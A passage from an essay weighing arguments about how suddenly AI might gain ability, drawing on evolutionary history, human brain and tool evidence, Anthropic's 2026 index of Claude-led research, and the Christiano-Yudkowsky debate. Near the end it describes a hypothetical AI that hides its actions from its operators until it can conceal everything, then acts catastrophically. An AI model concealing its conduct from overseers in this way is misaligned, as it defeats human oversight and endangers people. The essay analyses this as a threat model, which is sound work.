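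The joke is that Believer is far too cautious. His boldest forecast is that after another billion years of evolution, brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as ten years. When Skeptic demands the probability that a planet-sized brain could produce a complex new design in one day, Believer says ten percent, and Skeptic chokes. Yudkowsky had noted in his June post that a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

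Readers asked him how this was not a surface analogy, the kind of argument he had criticised Hanson for using. "It is", he answered in the comments. "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He evidently also wrote a further comment explaining that AIs are not like humans and their arrival won't be like ours. He had chosen the analogy using knowledge that it did not contain, mainly to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds ridiculous.

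The dialogue works as a reply to someone who dismisses a fast takeoff only because nothing like it has happened, since the same reasoning would have ruled out humans. But anyone with a wild forecast can use the same defence, and Skeptic would have been right to dismiss nearly all of the others. One reader made roughly this point, calling the dialogue a brilliant parable about what is possible that had no bearing on what is probable.

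### Hanson's test

Hanson wanted to check the theory against the past. *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008) appeared on the same day as Yudkowsky's June post and turned it into a ranking of innovations by how much they should raise the rate at which capability grows:

1. a new dominant optimization process, meaning natural selection, then human brains with culture, then a fully general AI;
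2. an improvement to the structure of such a process, such as cells, sex, writing or science;
3. an important object-level invention that makes others easier.

He reasoned that if the theory is right, natural selection and human culture should coincide with the largest speed-ups in history. Cells, sex, writing and science should coincide with much smaller ones, and everything else with smaller ones still.

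He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. Yudkowsky went through the same five in *Life's Story Continues* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

| Event | Date Hanson used | Place in Hanson's ranking | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 billion years ago | Second | Opened up many new designs; whether it was also a meta-level change is "a matter of taste" |
| Bacteria-like cells that grow in threads | 3.5 billion | Third at most | Unimportant |
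| Complex single cells | 1.8 billion | Third at most | Unimportant |
| Complex cells with sex | 1.1 billion | Second | The standard example of a rare meta-level change |
| Animals | 0.6 billion | Third at most | Opened up many new designs but left evolution working as before |

Hanson concluded that perhaps two of the five belonged in the second rank and none in the first. Human culture, which should have been among the greatest events, was far less noticeable. He granted that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match.

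The more recent evidence allowed a clearer test of Yudkowsky's theory. Growth had sped up with humans, with farming and with industry, and to Hanson the three increases seemed similar in size, whereas the theory implied that the first should have been by far the largest. The causes didn't fit the theory either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson thought farming began because people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which a small economy could not support. He took this as a warning that a machine able to change its own meta level might not have the wisdom to change it usefully.

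The fossil part of the test is weaker than it looks. Hanson's top rank contains only two past events, natural selection and human culture. Natural selection began before the first fossil cells, so it couldn't appear among the five. Human culture is about two million years old at most on his dates, which is the last 0.05% of the record. Readers objected that people are very noticeable if fossils include pottery and particle colliders. Hanson also had no measured growth rates for the five events, only a list of what palaeontologists find striking.

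Yudkowsky's reply also questioned what Hanson was trying to measure. In the November post *Observing Optimization*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the wolf population falls, even though evolution has produced a better design. He wanted instead to measure how fast a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change.

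He added that biologists have had the same trouble. George Williams, whose 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* criticized loose claims about evolutionary progress, noted that the lowly liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog. It swims to a snail, reproduces inside it in several forms, burrows out, and waits on a blade of grass for a sheep to eat it. There is no agreed way to measure how advanced that is. Yudkowsky also couldn't decide whether sex should lead to more species or fewer.

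He denied holding "meta-level determinism" at all. He split the speed of a search into three parts: how many better designs lie close to the present one, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the process uses them. Any of these can produce a large change, so an invention can be huge without being meta. Meta-level changes are rare in the record, he argued, because evolution has no foresight. A mutation that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so. (A reader replied that the two often go together, since faster-evolving offspring can outrun their parents' parasites.)

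Hanson wrote that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how heavily he relied on the abstractions, and that predicting a doubling time requires a closer fit to data than predicting that nobody will find rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian. Hanson had already asked a harder question in June: why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speed-up if past speed-ups and meta-level changes are unrelated?

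Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement in the end. Hanson accepted that meta-level innovations may well be larger than others on average, though he thought an innovation's "oomph" depended on much more than its level. I think the evidence supports that concession but little more. Yudkowsky's three-part account is a sensible way to think about evolution, but it has so many adjustable parts that it can fit almost any sequence of events, so its fit with the past is only weak evidence for it.

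A commenter under *SEQ RERUN: Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later LessWrong thread on Hanson's post, offered another defense of Yudkowsky's position. The commenter argued that a change to the meta level alters how quickly progress speeds up, so its effects should take longer to become visible. Hanson would then be wrong to look for a jump at the moment when sex or writing appeared. But the same delay should apply to an AI that has just begun to improve itself, which weakens the case for a sudden takeoff.

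### What biologists have learned since

Later work has moved some of the dates that Hanson used. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Edmund Moody, Sandra Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimate that this ancestor, the population of cells from which all known life descends, lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range from 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They used genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived. Both copies descend through it, so each gives a separate estimate of its date. They calibrated the rate of genetic change with much younger fossils. No fossils as old as the ancestor exist, so the date depends heavily on the model.

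The team inferred that the ancestor already had a genome much like a modern bacterium's, with at least 2.5 million letters coding for about 2,600 proteins. They also found signs of an early defence against viruses. The collision that formed the Moon probably sterilised the Earth about 4.5 billion years ago, so unless life began elsewhere, evolution had perhaps 300 million years to get from the first replicator to this cell. It then took more than two billion years to produce complex cells and about 3.6 billion to produce animals.

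These dates weaken part of the thought experiment. A modern bacterium dropped into the first tidal pool would have moved life forward by a few hundred million years at most, and only the alga and the worm would have saved billions. These dates also imply that the search did not keep getting faster, since a working cell appeared fairly quickly and most of life's history since then produced only similar cells. The first replicator is therefore a good precedent for a change in kind but a poor one for continuous acceleration.

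The date for sex is even less secure. Genes for meiosis, the cell division that sex requires, occur on every major branch of complex life, so most biologists infer that the common ancestor of all complex cells already had them. If they are right, the figure of 1.1 billion years is only the age of a fossil, and sex could be hundreds of millions of years older. Hanson's test can't show whether evolution sped up after sex began unless we know when that was.

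Yudkowsky may also have been too quick to dismiss complex cells. A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* cited the biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin (2010), who argued that mitochondria, which power complex cells, supplied enough energy for vastly larger genomes. Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov (2017) disputed their energy calculations. If Lane and Martin are right, a change in power supply gave evolution more new possibilities to search than most changes in how evolution works did.

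### The biologists' own list of transitions

Biologists have a better-known list of great changes, which neither man used as his main evidence. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (1995), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, identified eight:

- from replicating molecules to groups of them inside compartments;
- from separate replicators to chromosomes;
- from RNA that both stored information and did chemical work to DNA and proteins;
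- from simple cells to complex ones;
- from asexual clones to sexual populations;
- from single-celled organisms to animals, plants and fungi;
- from solitary animals to colonies with sterile workers;
- from primate societies to human societies with language.

In most of these, things that used to reproduce on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger, as the cells in an animal's body do. Several also changed how information passes from one generation to the next.

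Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list partly supports Yudkowsky, who named Szathmáry as the authority on early cells but had read only one chapter by him. Chromosomes, the genetic code, sex and language all changed how a search works or what it can remember, and the list leaves out farming and industry. But it also includes sterile ants, which transformed much less than writing did. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were looking for changes in organisation and did not claim that each one brought a surge in the rate of progress. Unlike most lists of precedents, theirs has a stated rule for what belongs on it, but the rule has nothing to do with speed.

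Some biologists have considered whether AI could be part of the next major evolutionary transition. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, examined the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) and returned to it with Michael Hochberg in 2025. They asked whether people and AI might come to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on the combination. The natural comparison is mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell and lost the ability to live alone. The prospect Yudkowsky describes, in which AI displaces people, would not be a transition of this kind, because people would not become part of anything larger. The history of life therefore offers precedents for both takeover and merger, and a forecaster needs some other reason to choose between them.

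### AI research by AI in 2026

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue about whether machines would speed up their own improvement, but there is now a little evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February.

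The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level below, it works under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at that level or higher. Anthropic found no work at the top level, where the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and release the solution with nobody involved.

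The top level is close to what Yudkowsky meant by an unprotected meta level, so the index does not test his full claim. People still supervise the work, and their brains are no faster than before. The present case looks more like his drug example, in which an invention affects the protected level without removing it. He expected only a moderate speed-up in that case.

The method also calls for some caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels, so the company was using its own product to grade that product. Such records may also leave out decisions that people make without writing them down, which could include the most important ones.

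Even if the 26% is exactly right, it measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. That is reasonable if "help" means only that AI contributes to a speedup. If the AI-led tasks used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74 times as fast, a gain of about 35%. Doubling the pace this way would require half of the work to become instantaneous. Claude's help with the remaining tasks could add to the gain, while checking its output and waiting for experiments to run would reduce it.

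The share has risen steeply since February, but it can't keep rising at that rate for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks by themselves, working at any one time, but adding agents may not speed up research proportionally. In Yudkowsky's terms, more agents add resources to the search, and he guessed that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population. If research behaved the same way, going from 1,000 searchers to 30,000 would make it about 50% faster. The gain may well be larger, since researchers, unlike mutations, can divide up a problem.

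The evidence would favour Yudkowsky if the time between equal gains in ability shortened as the AI-led share grew, by more than extra money and computing power would explain. Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly, so people may soon be able to repeat Hanson's test with dates accurate to the month.

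## How suddenly human abilities arose

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as his reason for doubting that minds get steeply harder to improve. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, so humans have evolved separately for less than 0.2% of the history of life. In that time, the human brain grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Building cities takes far more ability than cracking nuts with stones, as chimpanzees do, so a modest change in the brain, quick by evolution's standards, seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability.

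Biologists and archaeologists measure brains, skills and population separately, and the records look quite different, but in this argument all three rise together.

### What changed in the brain

Neuroscientists usually estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, a ratio of 3.1. But in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) compared the studies behind the human figure and put the range at 61 to 99 billion, which would make the ratio between 2.2 and 3.5.

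Biologists long explained human intelligence with the *encephalization quotient*, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score between seven and eight relative to mammals in general, higher than any other species. But Herculano-Houzel pointed out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas, even though they do worse on cognitive tests.

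Herculano-Houzel preferred to count cells, using a method she had developed with Roberto Lent that turns brain tissue into a uniform soup, so a small sample gives a reliable count. Her group found that the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs among kinds of mammal. As brains get larger, neurons become more thinly spread in rodents but stay densely packed in primates. A capuchin's 52-gram brain has more neurons than a capybara's 75-gram brain. The human brain has about as many neurons and other cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of its mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a fraction similar to that in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable among primates mainly for its total number of neurons.

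Her result is evidence against the idea that evolution had to invent a new kind of brain, but it isn't conclusive, because a count of cells leaves out how they connect. The total number of neurons is also not a sufficient measure of mental ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, held 97.5% of them. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

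### Steady growth or bursts

According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 millilitres, and *Homo sapiens* brains averaged 1,499 millilitres at their peak late in the Old Stone Age. That is 2.1 doublings in seven million years. If a generation is 25 years, the average brain grew by about 0.0005% per generation, or five cubic millimetres for a one-litre brain.

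Whether the growth came steadily or in bursts is harder to establish. Average brain size can rise because brains grow within a species over time or because a larger-brained species replaces a smaller-brained one, and earlier studies often mixed the two. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated the two processes statistically in a sample of 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and shared ancestry. Many of the dates, species labels and body weights are uncertain, so they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. For the 184 skulls with no matching body weight, they drew one at random from the plausible range. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones, with the steepest rise in Neanderthals. This contradicts the older view that brains grew in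 brief bursts and then stayed the same for long periods.

Du and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, also found a gradual trend in brain size. Change within lineages accounted for 64% of the trend, or 88% if one recognises fewer species. But they thought bursts of selection, separated by periods with no clear direction, had probably produced it. The bursts would be too brief to show up in the fossils we have.

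Other researchers do see steps in the growth of brain size. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) describes a gradual trend interrupted by large increases about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier increase, of 80%, came with *Homo erectus*.

Much of this disagreement comes from how finely people divide time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years, then analysed the same measurements at several time scales.

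| How Gingerich grouped the fossils | Pattern from oldest to most recent |
|---|---|
| No grouping | Mostly standstill |
| Periods of 50,000 years | Standstill, random drift, standstill, random drift |
| Periods of 100,000 years | Standstill, growth, standstill, growth |
| Periods of 200,000 years | Random drift, growth, random drift, growth |
| One straight line through everything | Steady growth |

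Gingerich preferred periods of 100,000 years because researchers can date the fossils only about that precisely. In that version, brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 years ago until the end of the last ice age. Most of the other versions also change pattern near those dates, so the turning points are probably real, although he found them blurred.

Gingerich also estimated that brain size typically shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is normal for living species in the wild. If every shift had been upwards, brains would have doubled in size in some 46 generations, or little more than a thousand years. The actual long-term rate was over a thousand times slower, because shifts up and down mostly cancelled out. The single-generation figure is rough, because he had to extrapolate it from much longer intervals.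 Even so, it means that a change could have taken only a few thousand years without this being detectable in fossils dated to the nearest 100,000.

Even a perfect record of brain size would be a poor guide to ability. Human brains have shrunk slightly since the end of the last ice age, yet people have invented farming, writing and industry in that time. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 millilitres, roughly the size of an ape's, but it made sophisticated tools less than 100,000 years ago, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

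Evolution may not have been selecting for larger brains. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human line. In the model, brains expand without direct selection for brain size, because their growth is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles. The link appears only if individuals face a difficult environment and have something like a culture that builds on itself. The model could match the fossils and still have the wrong cause, but anyone who treats brain growth as the result of a long search for intelligence has to consider it.

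### What the tools show

Many animals learn from one another. Culture is *cumulative* when people also improve what they have learned and pass the improvements on, until they have skills nobody could invent alone. Researchers call this the "ratchet effect", a term that *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) traces through the literature.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of cumulative culture by counting the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. Their sample had 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. To estimate how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with people who had never worked stone, and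 stones flaked at random. The range for these was one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

The oldest tools, made more than 1.8 million years ago, took 2 to 4 steps to make, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Tools from the next 1.2 million years took 4 to 7 steps, which is only just beyond what a beginner can manage. After about 600,000 years ago, tools took 5 to 18 steps.

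The rise did accelerate, but less than the word "boom" suggests. The most complex tools went from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, and from seven to 18 in the following 600,000. Measured in doublings, the second rise was a little over three times as fast as the first. Extending the earlier trend from 600,000 years ago to the present gives a maximum of about nine steps, half the true figure. The maximum also depends on how many tools from each period survive, and 62 sequences is a small sample for three million years.

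The date is better evidence that the ratchet was working by then than that it had just started. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people may have built up skills with wood, rope or nets earlier, which would have left no trace. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers had ever lost the skill. That would fit unbroken teaching going back more than two million years, but it would also fit repeated reinvention if beginners can work out the first techniques by themselves, as *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues.

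Archaeologists have a longer-running dispute about a much later date. Richard Klein, of Stanford University, argued that people who looked modern began to behave in fully modern ways only about 50,000 years ago. He suspected the cause was a genetic change that affected the brain, perhaps by making modern language possible. Yudkowsky's example of a sudden leap, the better tools and artifacts of the last few tens of thousands of years, fits this view.

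In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks showed that the behaviours that supposedly arrived together had appeared one at a time in Africa over more than 200,000 years. People there were making blades and grinding pigment well before 200,000 years ago, and were fishing and shaping bone by about 100,000 years ago. On this account, the change looks abrupt in Europe because people arrived there with skills that their ancestors had developed elsewhere. Klein replied that the early African examples were rare and some of the dates doubtful. Since then, archaeologists have found engraved ochre and shell beads about 75,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa, which makes a single revolution 50,000 years ago harder to defend.

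Neither side can rely much on the absence of objects. Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of hunter-gatherers and found that practical tools are far more likely than other items to contain parts that survive. People could have had rich traditions of tattoos, songs and carved wood and left behind only scrapers. An apparent burst of art may therefore reflect changes in materials or in where archaeologists have dug, as well as changes in minds.

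### Clever individuals or clever groups

If human success comes mainly from accumulated culture, comparing one person's brain with one chimpanzee's could be misleading, because the person can use what thousands of earlier people worked out. A fair comparison would use humans who had not yet learned much of that culture.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, came close to this by testing children aged two and a half, before they could read or go to school. They gave the same tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (Los Angeles Times, *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*). Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden object, judging quantities and working out how a tool causes an effect. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a pointing hand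 and understanding what somebody intends.

The children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tests, but the children did better than both ape species on the social tests. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on the physical tests too. Herrmann and colleagues took the results as support for the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others and gain most of their other advantages through those skills.

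The comparison has two weaknesses. First, human experimenters gave the tests, so the apes had to read the signals of another species while the children did not. The Los Angeles Times noted that the same day's issue of *Science* carried research from Harvard and Boston University in which apes and monkeys did well at reading intentions. Second, a two-and-a-half-year-old's brain is still developing. The result shows that humans don't begin with a large lead in physical reasoning, but an adult's lead could still come partly from brain growth after that age.

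Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, made the wider case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a staple of the local Yandruwandha people, but did not prepare it in the local way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills had normal human brains but did not know how to live in the area, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

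In a 2004 model, Henrich also showed how skills could begin to accumulate rather abruptly with little change in anybody's brain. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount *α*, but the copies vary, with a spread measured by *β*, and occasionally one is better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

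Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger group has more learners and so more lucky improvements. Skills build up in groups above a critical size and decay in smaller ones. If *α* is seven times *β*, the critical size is about 620 people, so a group of 400 slowly loses its skills. If clearer speech or more patient teaching reduces *α* to six times *β*, the critical size falls to about 230, and the same group's skills start to improve.

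The model relies heavily on the assumption that everybody can find and copy the best performer. Henrich used it to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have given up some tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that neither the archaeology nor studies of recent hunter-gatherers support a general link between population size and complex technology. The idea of a threshold doesn't depend on the Tasmanian case, however, because better teaching or memory could push a group across it at any population size.

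The brain still matters in the case for culture. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk or keep up with human children. Something in the human brain lets a child learn what the group knows. But being better at learning from others is different from being better at solving problems alone, which is what people usually have in mind when they compare a human brain with an ape's.

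### How many people there were

Population is a tempting measure of success because it reflects every skill that kept people alive. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson supposed that the human line grew from about 10,000 individuals to about 4 million over the two million years before farming. That 400-fold increase amounts to 8.6 doublings of about 230,000 years each, which is the doubling time for foraging in Hanson's series of growth speeds. At that rate, 0.0003% a year, a population of 10,000 would gain one person every 33 years.

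The doubling time is an average between two rough endpoints, and Hanson explicitly assumed steady growth between them. If the population had instead stayed at 10,000 until 100,000 years ago and then risen to 4 million by the start of farming, the endpoints would be the same, but each doubling during that rise would have taken about 10,000 years, some 22 times faster. A starting population of 100,000 would raise the average doubling time to about 380,000 years.

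Some geneticists think population growth was far from steady. Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred from the genomes of living people that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Other researchers dispute that collapse. Even an accurate count would be ambiguous evidence about human abilities, because much of the later increase came from people spreading into Asia, Australia and the Americas, and such a spread can multiply a population many times over while each band lives much as before.

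### Which jumps survive

A discontinuity is a jump far above an earlier trend, and most of the proposed examples look weak by that standard. Brain size has a long accelerating trend, perhaps with steps in it, and the cells of the human brain follow the ordinary primate pattern. The proposed revolution 50,000 years ago has lost much of its support. The rise in stone-tool complexity probably marks a transition to faster change, but the maximum of 18 steps was not hugely above the nine that the trend predicted. We can't tell whether population jumped without reliable figures between the endpoints, which nobody has yet.

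There was still one large jump in abilities. Nothing in the previous three billion years would have led anyone to predict a species that makes steel and vaccines. An observer who visited the Earth every ten million years would have found apes on one visit and cities on the next. But most of that change came in the last 10,000 years, when brains were if anything getting smaller, so a leap in the brain can't explain all of it.

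Neanderthals are further evidence that having the right kind of mind was not enough to produce the jump in abilities soon, or at all. Their brains were about as large as ours, and Scientific American reports that their tools took nine to 13 steps to make and that some were more complex than those of modern humans at the time. They had cumulative culture but went extinct without developing farming or cities.

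The best case for suddenness is therefore that human groups crossed a threshold in how well they keep and improve what they know. A small change in learning could have started the ratchet and led to very large effects, but these took a long time to become obvious. If the ratchet was working 600,000 years ago, about 24,000 generations passed before anyone started to farm. Whether machines have a similar threshold to cross is a separate question.

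## Whether the human case carries over to machines

If human groups did cross a threshold, the cause may have been some peculiarity of apes, or it may have been something general about how minds improve. People who expect AI to gain ability suddenly are betting on the general cause. Laid out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Human brains differ only slightly from the brains of other apes, and the difference arose quickly by evolutionary standards.
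2. Humans are vastly more powerful than other apes, and intelligence is the reason.
3. Natural selection favoured intelligence throughout, so power rose suddenly because of how intelligence works, and not because selection changed direction.
4. AI developers improve their systems in much the same way that natural selection improved brains.

If all of this holds, a modest improvement to an AI should at some point produce an enormous gain in what it can do. Evidence that people owe much of their power to accumulated culture already weakens the claim about intelligence, at least if intelligence means what one brain can do unaided. Most of the dispute since 2018 has been about what natural selection favoured and how closely AI development resembles natural selection.

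### The case from the hominid record

The longest defence of the comparison is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Yudkowsky made a narrower claim about evolution than the list above, arguing only that the fossils show no sign of minds becoming steeply harder to improve. On the dates he used, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.

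He admitted that three named fossils are weak evidence, because nobody has shown that the two steps between them were equally large. He then asked how the world would look if brains had become steeply harder to improve. Species that started behind would have had time to catch up. While our ancestors were slowly turning a simple protolanguage into full grammar, chimpanzees would have reached protolanguage too. We would see several nearly matched intelligent species, just as there are millions of poisonous species and none has taken over by having far better poison.

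Until about 40,000 years ago, at least one other species, the Neanderthals, nearly matched modern humans. The gap between humans and their nearest living relatives is so wide partly because closer relatives died out, and modern humans may have contributed to their extinction.

His other argument comes from genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N*, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06% chance and takes over two million years. Tiny improvements would rarely have spread, so the mutations that built the human brain, including the late ones, must each have raised fitness by a fair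 amount.

But the mutations spread because they increased the number of surviving offspring, which is not a measure of how much intelligence they added. Yudkowsky noted that if everyone prefers the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer brings a disproportionately large reproductive advantage. Culture could have a similar effect, because being slightly better at learning from others helps more when the others know more. Mutations could therefore have kept spreading even as each one added less than the last to what a brain can do by itself.

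Yudkowsky thought that selection for intelligence had almost certainly grown stronger as hominids came to compete by their wits, and that this could explain why brain growth sped up. So he took the record to show that brains did not become much harder to improve, but not that they became easier to improve. The explosive part of his forecast comes from the idea that an AI would improve itself.

He was less clear about what had improved. In one passage he guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in the brain's algorithms, since evolution would have produced us much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough. In another he stressed that human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Both could be true, but they suggest different things about AI, because developers can add computing power gradually, whereas a better algorithm might arrive all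 at once.

### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal, so he expected no sudden leap. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample because they share most of our biology but have had almost no effect on the world.

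Christiano answered that chimpanzees had never faced much selection for the abilities that made humans powerful, because technology, science and passing on knowledge have little effect on how many offspring a chimpanzee leaves. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at these things, but a change spreads only if it benefits the individuals who carry it, and much of the benefit of culture goes to the group and to later generations. Once circumstances changed and such skills began to help individuals reproduce, the skills could improve quickly because there had been little earlier selection for them. AI developers reward usefulness at every stage, so he expected it to grow more smoothly. In a podcast interview he suggested that a brain no smarter than a crow's might outcompete humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

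The biological evidence is compatible with Christiano's account but doesn't establish it. González-Forero's model, in which brains expand without direct selection for their size, fits the account well. But nobody has a good date for when selection for culture became strong, and without one we can't tell whether ability rose smoothly from then on.

Yudkowsky replied three years later in a commentary on Christiano's essay, which opens the discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim at general ability. But he argued that natural selection had never favoured humans for building nuclear plants either. It had favoured chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics. He concluded that it must be possible to turn a mind suited to a chimpanzee's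 problems into one that can handle a vastly wider range by making a small change. He thought this was a fact about the possible designs for minds, regardless of what selection had favoured at the time.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a LessWrong reply to Christiano, defends a similar conclusion more cautiously. It compares evolution to a walker who crosses a landscape in short steps and sees only the ground nearby, where height stands for ability. If the walker's height changes suddenly, there must be a cliff, so the human case is weak evidence that cliffs exist. A commenter defended Christiano by arguing that the walker may have been wandering about the plain until very recently, so the climb could have been a smooth slope that looks like a cliff only on a graph covering hundreds of millions of years.

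Yudkowsky is right that a route from ape-like abilities to very general ones exists, since humans took it. But he needed to show that AI developers will reach that route before they have built many useful things along more gradual ones. He also attributed part of the human achievement to "added cognitive tech" that required no new brains. This tech is largely culture, so the small change in brains did less by itself than his argument suggests.

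Much of his commentary attacked the idea that something with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. These are poor examples, because customers gather in one marketplace or adopt one currency for reasons that have little to do with how good the runner-up is. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is a better example because he says it broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of new technology.

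His best example is the first nuclear reactor. In Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in the pile could have brought that average below 1, and the reaction would have died away. But the reactor has this threshold because neutrons produce more neutrons, and anyone who uses it as a model for AI must first show that intelligence feeds back on itself as strongly.

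Thresholds can also lie in an AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, while one able to hide everything would act. The two systems might be very similar, but people would notice nothing until the second one caused a catastrophe. The smooth growth in ability that Christiano describes would be little reassurance in that case, unless somebody had been measuring the ability to hide.

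In 2021 Yudkowsky also complained that nobody could describe the intermediate AI that Christiano expected, which would be general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself and end the world. This complaint has held up poorly, because language models that write software and, by Anthropic's count, lead about a quarter of the company's AI research are at least plausible candidates. They haven't transformed the economy yet, so Christiano's forecast remains open.

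### Whether developers would miss what evolution missed

Christiano's objection assumes that natural selection left something valuable unused for a long time and that developers would not. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined both assumptions. He first asked why other animals have so little culture, and gave rough probabilities for three explanations.

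| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
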